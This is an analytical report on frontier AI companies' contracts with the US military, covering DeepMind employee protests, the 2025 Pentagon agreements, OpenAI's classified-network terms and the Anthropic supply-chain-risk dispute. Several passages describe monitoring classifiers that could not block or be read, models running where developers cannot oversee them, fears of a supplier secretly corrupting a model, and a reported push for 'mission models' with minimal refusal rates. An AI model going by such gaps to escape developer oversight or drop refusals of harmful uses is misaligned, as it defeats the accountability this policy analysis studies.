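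Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and came to object to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had not been building weapons, but she objected to the general-purpose AI the company was racing to develop, so moving her to a civilian team would not have satisfied her. She also published her employment contract, which forbade her from ever disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, writes that the company is now considering changing that clause.

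Other London staff have tried to organize a union. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition, and Unite joined the request. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true, because only union members had voted. Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognize a union (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The same unions had previously applied to the committee over Google UK (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025).

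By December about 1,200 London employees were preparing to vote on union recognition. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists demands for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management says a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more, so the unions could win the vote and still have no formal say over military contracts.

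A right to refuse projects would let engineers avoid work they object to, but it would have little effect on the Pentagon's access to Gemini. If one engineer declined to install the model on a military network, a colleague could do it. Anyone who kept working on Gemini itself would still be improving the military's version. A strike by the people who train Gemini would have more effect, because it could hold back future models. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford a strike, but that DeepMind's staff were not close to striking.

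### Access and responsibility

| Boundary | How long it held | What it kept from the military | What the military could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's terms of sale | About nine years, until the 2023 merger | Probably most of DeepMind's own research | AI from other developers |
| Withdrawal from Maven | From March 2019 | Google's work on drone video, for nine months at most | The same kind of work from Palantir, Anduril and others |
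| Weapons pledge | June 2018 to February 2025 | Software that Google would have built for weapons | Google's cloud services; weapons software from other firms |
| Laboratory separate from sales arm | Still in place | Nothing | Gemini, including on classified networks |

The 2014 condition lasted longest, but it ended once DeepMind had a product that the Pentagon wanted to buy. It is hard to say what the Pentagon lost while the condition held. DeepMind was best known in those years for programs that played Go and predicted the shapes of proteins, but its researchers might have done valuable military work if Google had allowed it.

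Google's caution did delay the arrival of its own models on classified networks. Claude had been available there through Palantir since late 2024, about a year and a half before Gemini. The Pentagon therefore already had a frontier model and was only waiting for another supplier. The delay mattered more in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude and Google had not yet signed an agreement, but OpenAI and xAI were ready to sell.

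The division between DeepMind and Google Cloud has changed only who is responsible for military use. Google Cloud signs the contract, the Pentagon decides what is lawful, and DeepMind's researchers can truthfully say that they work on a general model. Before the 2023 merger, DeepMind's leaders could point to a condition that covered their own laboratory, but that laboratory now trains the model that Google sells to the Pentagon.

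## How closely do frontier AI companies work with the Pentagon now?

Four frontier AI companies, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, agreed in the summer of 2025 to build prototypes for the US military. In 2026 The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages. The government blacked out much of the text, but the rest describes an exchange of plans, test data and advice as well as a sale of software.

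### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the four awards on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. At least two, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, are "other transaction" agreements, which let the military pay for prototypes outside most of its usual purchasing rules. The ceiling is a poor guide to how much the military has actually paid. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's award at $1,999,999, about 1 percent of the ceiling, though that may count only the money committed so far.

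Descriptions of the work differ by source. OpenAI emphasized administration, such as health care for military families, data on purchasing and cyber defense. The Pentagon's notice of the same award put warfighting first. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would prototype "agentic workflows", in which AI agents take over mundane tasks. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon did not specify the missions when it announced all four awards.

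The contract papers are broader than any of these descriptions. The prototypes should "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and Biddle lists uses from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. MIT could apply its 1969 rule against developing weapons because the Poseidon guidance contract named a missile. A similar committee at OpenAI could not have judged this contract by its subject because the company was offering a general technology that the military would later adapt to its own tasks.

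### What passes in each direction

All four agreements contain an information-sharing clause under which the companies may receive test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. One stated purpose of the mission briefings is to inform the "development / release of technologies", so the Pentagon expected them to influence what the companies build.

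In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how well their models perform, and predict what later models will do. Google also agreed to give briefings on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join the military in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated situation.

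The companies also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest, and that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts. The conflict is real, but only the companies know what their unreleased models can do, so the Pentagon can't get the forecasts anywhere else. It could, however, have an independent group check them. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center with no AI product to sell, already does similar work on security.

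All four contracts include a passage anticipating "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues from this that the companies agreed to build autonomous systems long before they announced "red lines" against autonomous weapons. The wording supports a weaker claim, because it names autonomous systems only as one area where refined models should help, and the term covers supply trucks as well as weapons.

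### What could return to general research

If a military test shows that a model often misreads radar images, the company may not be allowed to put those images into its general training data. But its researchers can learn about the weakness in a single conversation with people on the military project, then work on it with public images. The next civilian model will then read radar images better, and so will every military version made from it.

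Biddle mentions no clause that bars staff on these projects from general research or stops a company from using what it learns, although the redacted text could contain one. Secrecy rules do limit what staff can share, because only people with clearances may see classified information.

The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train models on classified data. At the time, models on classified networks could read secret documents but not learn from them. Under the plan The Decoder describes, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only cleared employees would have access. The companies would train separate versions for the military, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. These versions would probably have to stay on classified networks, since a model can repeat parts of its training data. The cleared employees could still return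 to civilian projects knowing more about which training methods work.

### OpenAI's terms for classified work

Early in 2026 the Pentagon negotiated amendments so that it could use the companies' models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI agreed to its amendment on February 27. The amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to help military staff install and use the system, working inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in war. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

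The next day, OpenAI published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which says the models run only on cloud servers, never on a device such as a drone. OpenAI says it controls the safety software around the models, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. It also names three red lines: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

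The contract language that OpenAI published is less restrictive than those red lines. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that no law forbids the Pentagon to use lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to current law and policy even if these change, but the published clause on human control gives no date for the law and policy it refers to.

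The cloud restriction is a stronger safeguard, because a drone can consult a model in a distant data center only while its data link works. The published terms don't prevent an analyst from asking the model to rank targets for an officer to approve, and there is more evidence of this kind of weapons use than of any other.

Google's researchers probably can't see how Gemini behaves on military networks. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach, with cleared staff who can watch for signs that the model is misbehaving. These staff also help military units get more out of the model and may later return to frontier research with what they have learned, so a company that wants to supervise military use closely has to accept less separation between military work and research.

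### The dispute over "mission models"

One released document, an amended OpenAI contract numbered P00003, concerns "mission models" for the military with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a request. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to it.

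There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and the document isn't marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government also signed a separate paper on February 6 indicating that they had agreed to a version of P00003. When The Intercept asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then told Biddle that there might be "wires crossing" between the released papers and the actual contract.

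The February 6 signatures don't settle the matter, because the two sides could have signed a different text with the same number. The lawyer's confirmation would be strong evidence if the lawyer had compared the versions, but the quick retraction makes that doubtful. Releasing the signed contract would resolve the question.

Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, and it already had a model close to that in Anthropic's Claude Gov. Refusals matter more on a classified network because the developer may have no other way to stop a particular use.

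### The supply chain from laboratory to soldier

A frontier model can pass through several groups between the researchers who train it and the soldier who uses it. The arrangement differs by company, and some models skip one of these groups.

| Stage | Examples | Separation from the research laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | None |
| Government version | Claude Gov, Gemini for Government, ChatGPT Gov, Grok for Government | Same company, through another team or a subsidiary |
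| Cloud host | Microsoft for ChatGPT Gov; Google Cloud for Gemini | Separate company for OpenAI; same company for Google |
| Integrator | Palantir, Ask Sage | Separate company |
| Classified network | Military networks for secret data and above | Separate computers under Pentagon control, where the developer's own engineers may work |
| User | Targeting officer, intelligence analyst | Separate organization |

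OpenAI holds its award through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, much as Google sells to the government through Google Public Sector. ChatGPT Gov can run in Microsoft's ordinary cloud or its government cloud, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). CDAO explained that in 2025 the combatant commands and the Joint Staff got commercial models through an Army service that runs on Ask Sage software, while other staff used them in the Maven Smart System and a data platform called Advana. An officer choosing targets and an official checking a budget could therefore be using the same base model.

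According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic supplied the military through Palantir, which built Claude into its own products, and through the $200 million pilot, in which the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence. xAI, which develops Grok, is closer to the military than it was in 2025 because it now belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon.

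The supply chain between an AI company and a soldier can include three or four separate organizations without limiting what the soldier receives. Microsoft doesn't make the model less capable by hosting it, and Palantir makes it more useful for targeting. The separation mainly affects who knows how the model is used. The integrator knows what its product does and the military unit knows what it asked, but the researchers who trained the model may know neither.

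### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), permits "lawful operational use" and lists warfighting, intelligence and ordinary administration among its purposes.

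The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, an informal label for systems with a higher classification. Some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what they would cost.

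The Pentagon described all eight as frontier AI companies, but they do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make leading closed models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services, and Nvidia designs the chips. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter in July. If one of the three leading developers withdrew, the Pentagon would have only two comparable suppliers left.

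The Pentagon would also have open-weight models. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said the agreements included open-source providers, which he called a new effort for the department. Open-weight models strengthen the Pentagon's position in any later dispute, because a developer can't take back a copy the Pentagon has already downloaded.

Warren complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, whether any had received narrower terms than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, and whether AI helps select targets "at any stage". She is a Democratic opponent of the administration and calls the Iran war illegal, but her complaint about missing details is consistent with what Breaking Defense found. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's restrictions are typical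 of the eight.

### GenAI.mil and office work

The most widely used military AI service is GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The June figure is more likely the total number of people who had tried the service, because the Pentagon's own total at the start of May was 1.3 million.

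Use of GenAI.mil has kept growing. More than 2 million people used the platform in one week, Graham (2026) reported in September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. About half a million were "power users", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*.

Much of this is office work. Pentagon officials have used the platform to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The Pentagon also counts hundreds of thousands of "agents" on it, but these may be little more than saved instructions, since users reportedly couldn't build true agents there. These totals don't show how much the military uses AI for weapons, because a single targeting cell on a classified network would barely change the number of users.

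The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff can use the military version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). This version was released after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

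OpenAI was a willing supplier, but its chatbot reached the platform more than 14 months after its Pentagon award and almost nine months after Gemini. Neither figure measures a loss of capability, because the award was for prototypes and many staff already had other ways to use commercial models. But the delays show that ordinary approvals can hold up a product for longer than the three to ten months that open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

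### Evidence of weapons use

The public record of what frontier models do for the military is thin, and most of what there is concerns Claude.

| Use | Model | Evidence | Weapons use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying targets in Iran | Claude | Wall Street Journal report, cited by Biddle | Yes |
| Capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Claude | Press reports, cited by Engadget | Unclear |
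| Analyzing imagery and intelligence | Anthropic's technology | *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* | Yes, if it informs a strike |
| Drafting reports to Congress | GenAI.mil models | Hale | No |
| Military health care and purchasing data | OpenAI prototypes | OpenAI's plans in June 2025 | No |

Claude appears most often on the list because it was on classified systems well before other companies' models. The Pentagon has since moved Maven's targeting work to other suppliers, so at least one of their models presumably now does what Claude did, though public accounts don't identify which one.

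Biddle cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones that run machine learning software on Nvidia chips, but he doesn't connect the software to a model from any of the four companies. Nvidia can therefore contribute to autonomous weapons by selling chips, whatever the terms of the model developers' contracts.

### Why both sides want to work closely

The Pentagon wants access to the companies' people as well as their products. When CDAO announced the 2025 awards, it said they would give the military access to the companies' talent and help the companies understand national security needs. Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the department's January 2026 strategy also encouraged closer work with the companies, through measurable "pace-setting projects", powers to remove bureaucratic barriers and mandatory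 access to data. Having several suppliers also protects the Pentagon from relying on just one, and Michael called such reliance "irresponsible" after the dispute with Anthropic.

Officials also point to foreign rivals. Graham reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, when asked about calls to slow AI development, said "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong approach. His comparison makes sense for a slowdown across the whole American industry, but it is a weaker argument against one company's refusal to sell to the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could still buy from the others.

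OpenAI gives a similar reason, arguing that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adding AI to their own systems. It also says a good future requires close cooperation between AI developers and democratic government. It said it hoped its agreement would calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. Anthropic has not objected to military work in general. It welcomed its 2025 award as part of a commitment to national security, and its later dispute with the Pentagon was over two particular uses.

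OpenAI also makes a safety argument, that a company with its own cleared staff and monitoring software can find out how the military uses its models. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. OpenAI's cleared employees might be able to find out in a similar case, but if the answer were classified, they could not tell the public or most of their colleagues.

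## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models?

Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon with two limits on its use, but the Pentagon rejected the limits and switched to other suppliers. The episode is the best available measurement of how quickly a military customer can replace a frontier AI supplier. It can't show how well a planned separation works, because Anthropic did not set out to separate its research from military work.

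Anthropic started in an unusually strong position. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February 2026 that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through Palantir, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran only in unclassified ones. Briefly's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* mentions a second large model on the classified networks, though not a frontier model.

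### From contract talks to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025 and had cleared the company for top secret work after an 18-month review. The usage policy for Claude Gov customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

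Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two bans. It could not see what the military asked Claude. A monitoring program on Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but the program could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) replied that both categories had wide gray areas and that the military could not negotiate individual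 uses with a supplier.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions if officials called them in real time. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander could reasonably object to having to phone a company during an operation.

The capture of Venezuela's president in early January made the Pentagon more worried. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access to that AI. Michael told Fortune (2026) he then warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the software might fail or refuse a request in the next fight. He called it a "whoa moment" for leaders who had no alternative supplier. On January 9 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

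Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's other partners. He also raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply things it needs for national defense. Amodei refused on February 26.

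On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks, according to Scientific American.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but they never reached a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Lin dates that order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6. In May, when the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight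 other companies, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, DW reported.

### How long the replacement took

Michael gave his progress report on September 10, so the interval since the formal designation is:

March 3 to September 10 = 191 days, or a little over six months

He told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest was on track to move by the end of the month, Vincent reports. The Pentagon had already missed the 180-day deadline, which passed on September 1 or 2. Finishing on September 30 would have taken 211 days. There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon finished the move in September or later.

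Taken at face value, Michael's estimate puts the relocated share at about 90 percent on September 10, but he might have been counting systems, users or requests. The remaining tenth might include the hardest systems to change.

The Maven targeting work moved sooner. TaxHeal's *Pentagon Tests OpenAI and Google Models to Replace Anthropic’s Claude*, a secondhand account from late May, describes Claude as still deeply embedded in Maven. At the time, 25 "super users" were giving identical prompts to the candidate replacements in a separate test. In September, Michael said the change had happened "months ago". If he meant at least two months, it came between late May and about July 10.

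| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's deadline to OpenAI's agreement | Same day |
| Designation to the end of Claude's use in Maven | About 12 to 18 weeks |
| Designation to about 90 percent of classified work moved | At most 191 days |
| Designation to the planned finish | 211 days |

The Pentagon found a willing supplier almost immediately, and most of the delay came from engineering and approvals. Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But some of these agencies may have stopped using Claude without replacing it, which is easier. Maven needed more work because Palantir had built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild parts of it with other AI, according to Circlo.

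Replacing a supplier without a head start would probably take longer than 191 days. OpenAI, Google and xAI had been building military prototypes since the summer of 2025, and Pentagon leaders had worried about depending on Claude since January. Counting from January, the replacement took about eight months.

The Pentagon might have replaced the models faster if the work had been more urgent. It had allowed itself six months. According to Particle News's summary of a March Reuters report, some units were stalling or planned to return to Claude if Anthropic and the Pentagon settled.

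Because Claude remained in use, these intervals overstate any delay in weapons use. Biddle notes that US Central Command reportedly used it to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth announced the ban. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On the public evidence, the military always had a frontier model for targeting, so the delay may have been close to zero.

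Anthropic could not have caused a much longer delay by stopping abruptly. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic could have withheld support and newer versions and demanded that the Pentagon stop using the old one, but the installed copy would still have worked while the Pentagon looked for a replacement.

### What the Pentagon lost

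Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. But he is a party to the dispute, having led the negotiations and written the four-page memo that justified the designation. MeriTalk reported that he had also predicted minimal disruption.

His comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. If the ban kept newer versions of Claude out of Maven, users were comparing a new ChatGPT with a Claude model several months old. They may well have preferred ChatGPT, but their preference would not show that the Pentagon had done better by excluding Anthropic.

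Accounts from March are much less favorable. Military staff, contractors and officials told Reuters that Claude was better for their existing work. Some staff went back to processing data by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers missed Claude Code. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Parameter.

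These people also had reasons to resist the change, since they knew Claude well and contractors faced the cost of rebuilding their products. They spoke before they had much experience with the replacements. If Michael's figures are right, Saunders's estimate was far too long for Maven and most other classified work, though it could still be right for some systems that had not moved by September.

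The Pentagon does not seem to have published the results from the 25 super users, which would be better evidence than either side's impressions. It has not published the total cost of the move either. The public evidence suggests that productivity fell temporarily, especially in programming and data analysis, but shows no clear sign of lasting damage to targeting.

Cybersecurity may be an exception. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, and later gave government partners access. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began to deploy it. One part of the department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while others were removing its older ones, which suggests that the replacements lacked some of what Anthropic could offer.

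The dispute may also have interrupted work on preventing the use of AI for weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these orders affected the detection project.

Contractors had used Claude to write software and build workflows, and some of that work probably remained after the Pentagon replaced the model. Circlo reports that some contractors were "slow-rolling" the change so that they could build more with Claude first.

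### Two lawsuits under two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The older law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

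In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this argument after Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do this, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of the model.

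Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. Testing can miss a hidden flaw, so the government's concern had some basis. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, so its remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company. Lin found that reason hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and with Michael's decision to keep negotiating after the designation.

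The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI purchases during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude under the 2018 law even after Lin's injunction.

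The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority used dictionary definitions of key terms when Congress's own wording indicated a different kind of threat.

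Both rulings can take effect because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes. Lin's ruling remained in force against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company. The courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth had acted within the Constitution, and the D.C. Circuit found that he had.

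On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing. The government might also challenge Lin's ruling, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected.

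### What a company can still refuse

Neither court required Anthropic to drop its limits or the Pentagon to buy a product that came with them. Even Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the technology will be available (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

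That is a fair reason to change suppliers, but it does not by itself justify a security designation. A Lawfare article argues that the government can stop using a supplier under ordinary law. However, the designation let the Pentagon make its contractors remove Claude too, which may have sped up the replacement.

The main legal uncertainty for a company that wants to enforce a boundary is how much the government may punish it beyond taking its business elsewhere. Anthropic told Lin's court that fully enforcing the government's measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Those estimates included the wider bans that Lin blocked, so the designation still in force should cost Anthropic less.

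Contractors may still avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors unsure how it affects them. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is plausible because losing a large Pentagon business would cost a contractor much more than changing its AI model.

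The ruling may also make disputes less visible. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicizing disagreements with the Pentagon. A company could still privately refuse to allow a particular use, but its employees and the public would be less likely to learn what the military had asked for, particularly when the contract is secret.

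Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether it could force an AI company to supply a model without restrictions. If it can, the Pentagon might overcome a company's refusal without even the months of work it took to replace Claude. By September, the Pentagon had less need for that power because it had other suppliers that accepted its "all lawful" standard.

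## Which arrangements could limit weapons use, and is separation worth having if it cannot?

Because of Anthropic's contract limits, the Pentagon spent some months rebuilding before other suppliers took over most of the work. A company or university that wants a longer-lasting limit can choose among several arrangements, but each blocks only some of the ways research reaches weapons.

| Arrangement | Route it closes | Who enforces it | How it fails |
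|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on a divested laboratory | That laboratory's own weapons contracts | The former parent, in court | Vague terms, expiry, other contractors |
| Contract limits | Named uses of one supplier's model | The supplier, if it can see the use | Hidden use, or a new supplier |
| Technical limits kept by the supplier | Uses that its software can detect or block | The supplier's staff | Isolated networks, copied weights |
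| Right of staff to refuse | The labor of people who object | Managers, unions or courts | Colleagues do the work |
| University ban | Military projects on campus | University committees | Narrow definitions, other institutes, repeal |
| Law | The banned use, whoever supplies it | Courts and government auditors | Secrecy, repeal, foreign militaries |

### Covenants and contract limits

Stanford's trustees rejected covenants restricting SRI's work when they gave it up. A university that imposed such covenants would have to monitor a laboratory it no longer owned and sue if the laboratory broke them, with little to gain from winning. A stronger covenant could let an outside foundation sue and make the laboratory forfeit property if the foundation won, but the Pentagon could still take the contract elsewhere.

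Contract limits on use reach further, because they can still apply after a product is delivered. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) argues that company red lines matter only when backed by enforceable technical and contractual safeguards, and otherwise work mainly as signals. Anthropic's limits were contractually binding but had almost no technical safeguards behind them, since the company couldn't see what the military asked Claude. OpenAI has more technical control, but Transformer notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in its contract language.

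### Turner's framework

Alex Turner's proposal to Google, which he later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, ties each use of a model to a place where the company can watch it. It has three tiers:

- The company runs the model in its own cloud, where it can monitor use and suspend a customer.
- The computers stand on the customer's site but stay connected to the company, which keeps the same powers.
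- The model runs on an isolated network, where the company has none of these powers. Turner would allow only uses such as translation, logistics and maintenance there, with models limited to a single task and licenses that expire after 12 months.

Targeting would have to run on one of the two connected tiers. The company would need the technical ability to cut off a user within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. A 72-hour cutoff would be slow in a war like the one with Iran.

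Turner's rule on targeting requires more than a person to approve each strike. A system would fail if it recommended targets too fast for anyone to judge them. But the pace of strikes alone doesn't show whether people exercised judgment. The thousand targets struck on the first day of the Iran war average one every 86 seconds, but if 20 officers shared the work, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Turner's reviewers would also consider the quality of the information, the design of the screen and the difficulty of the decision.

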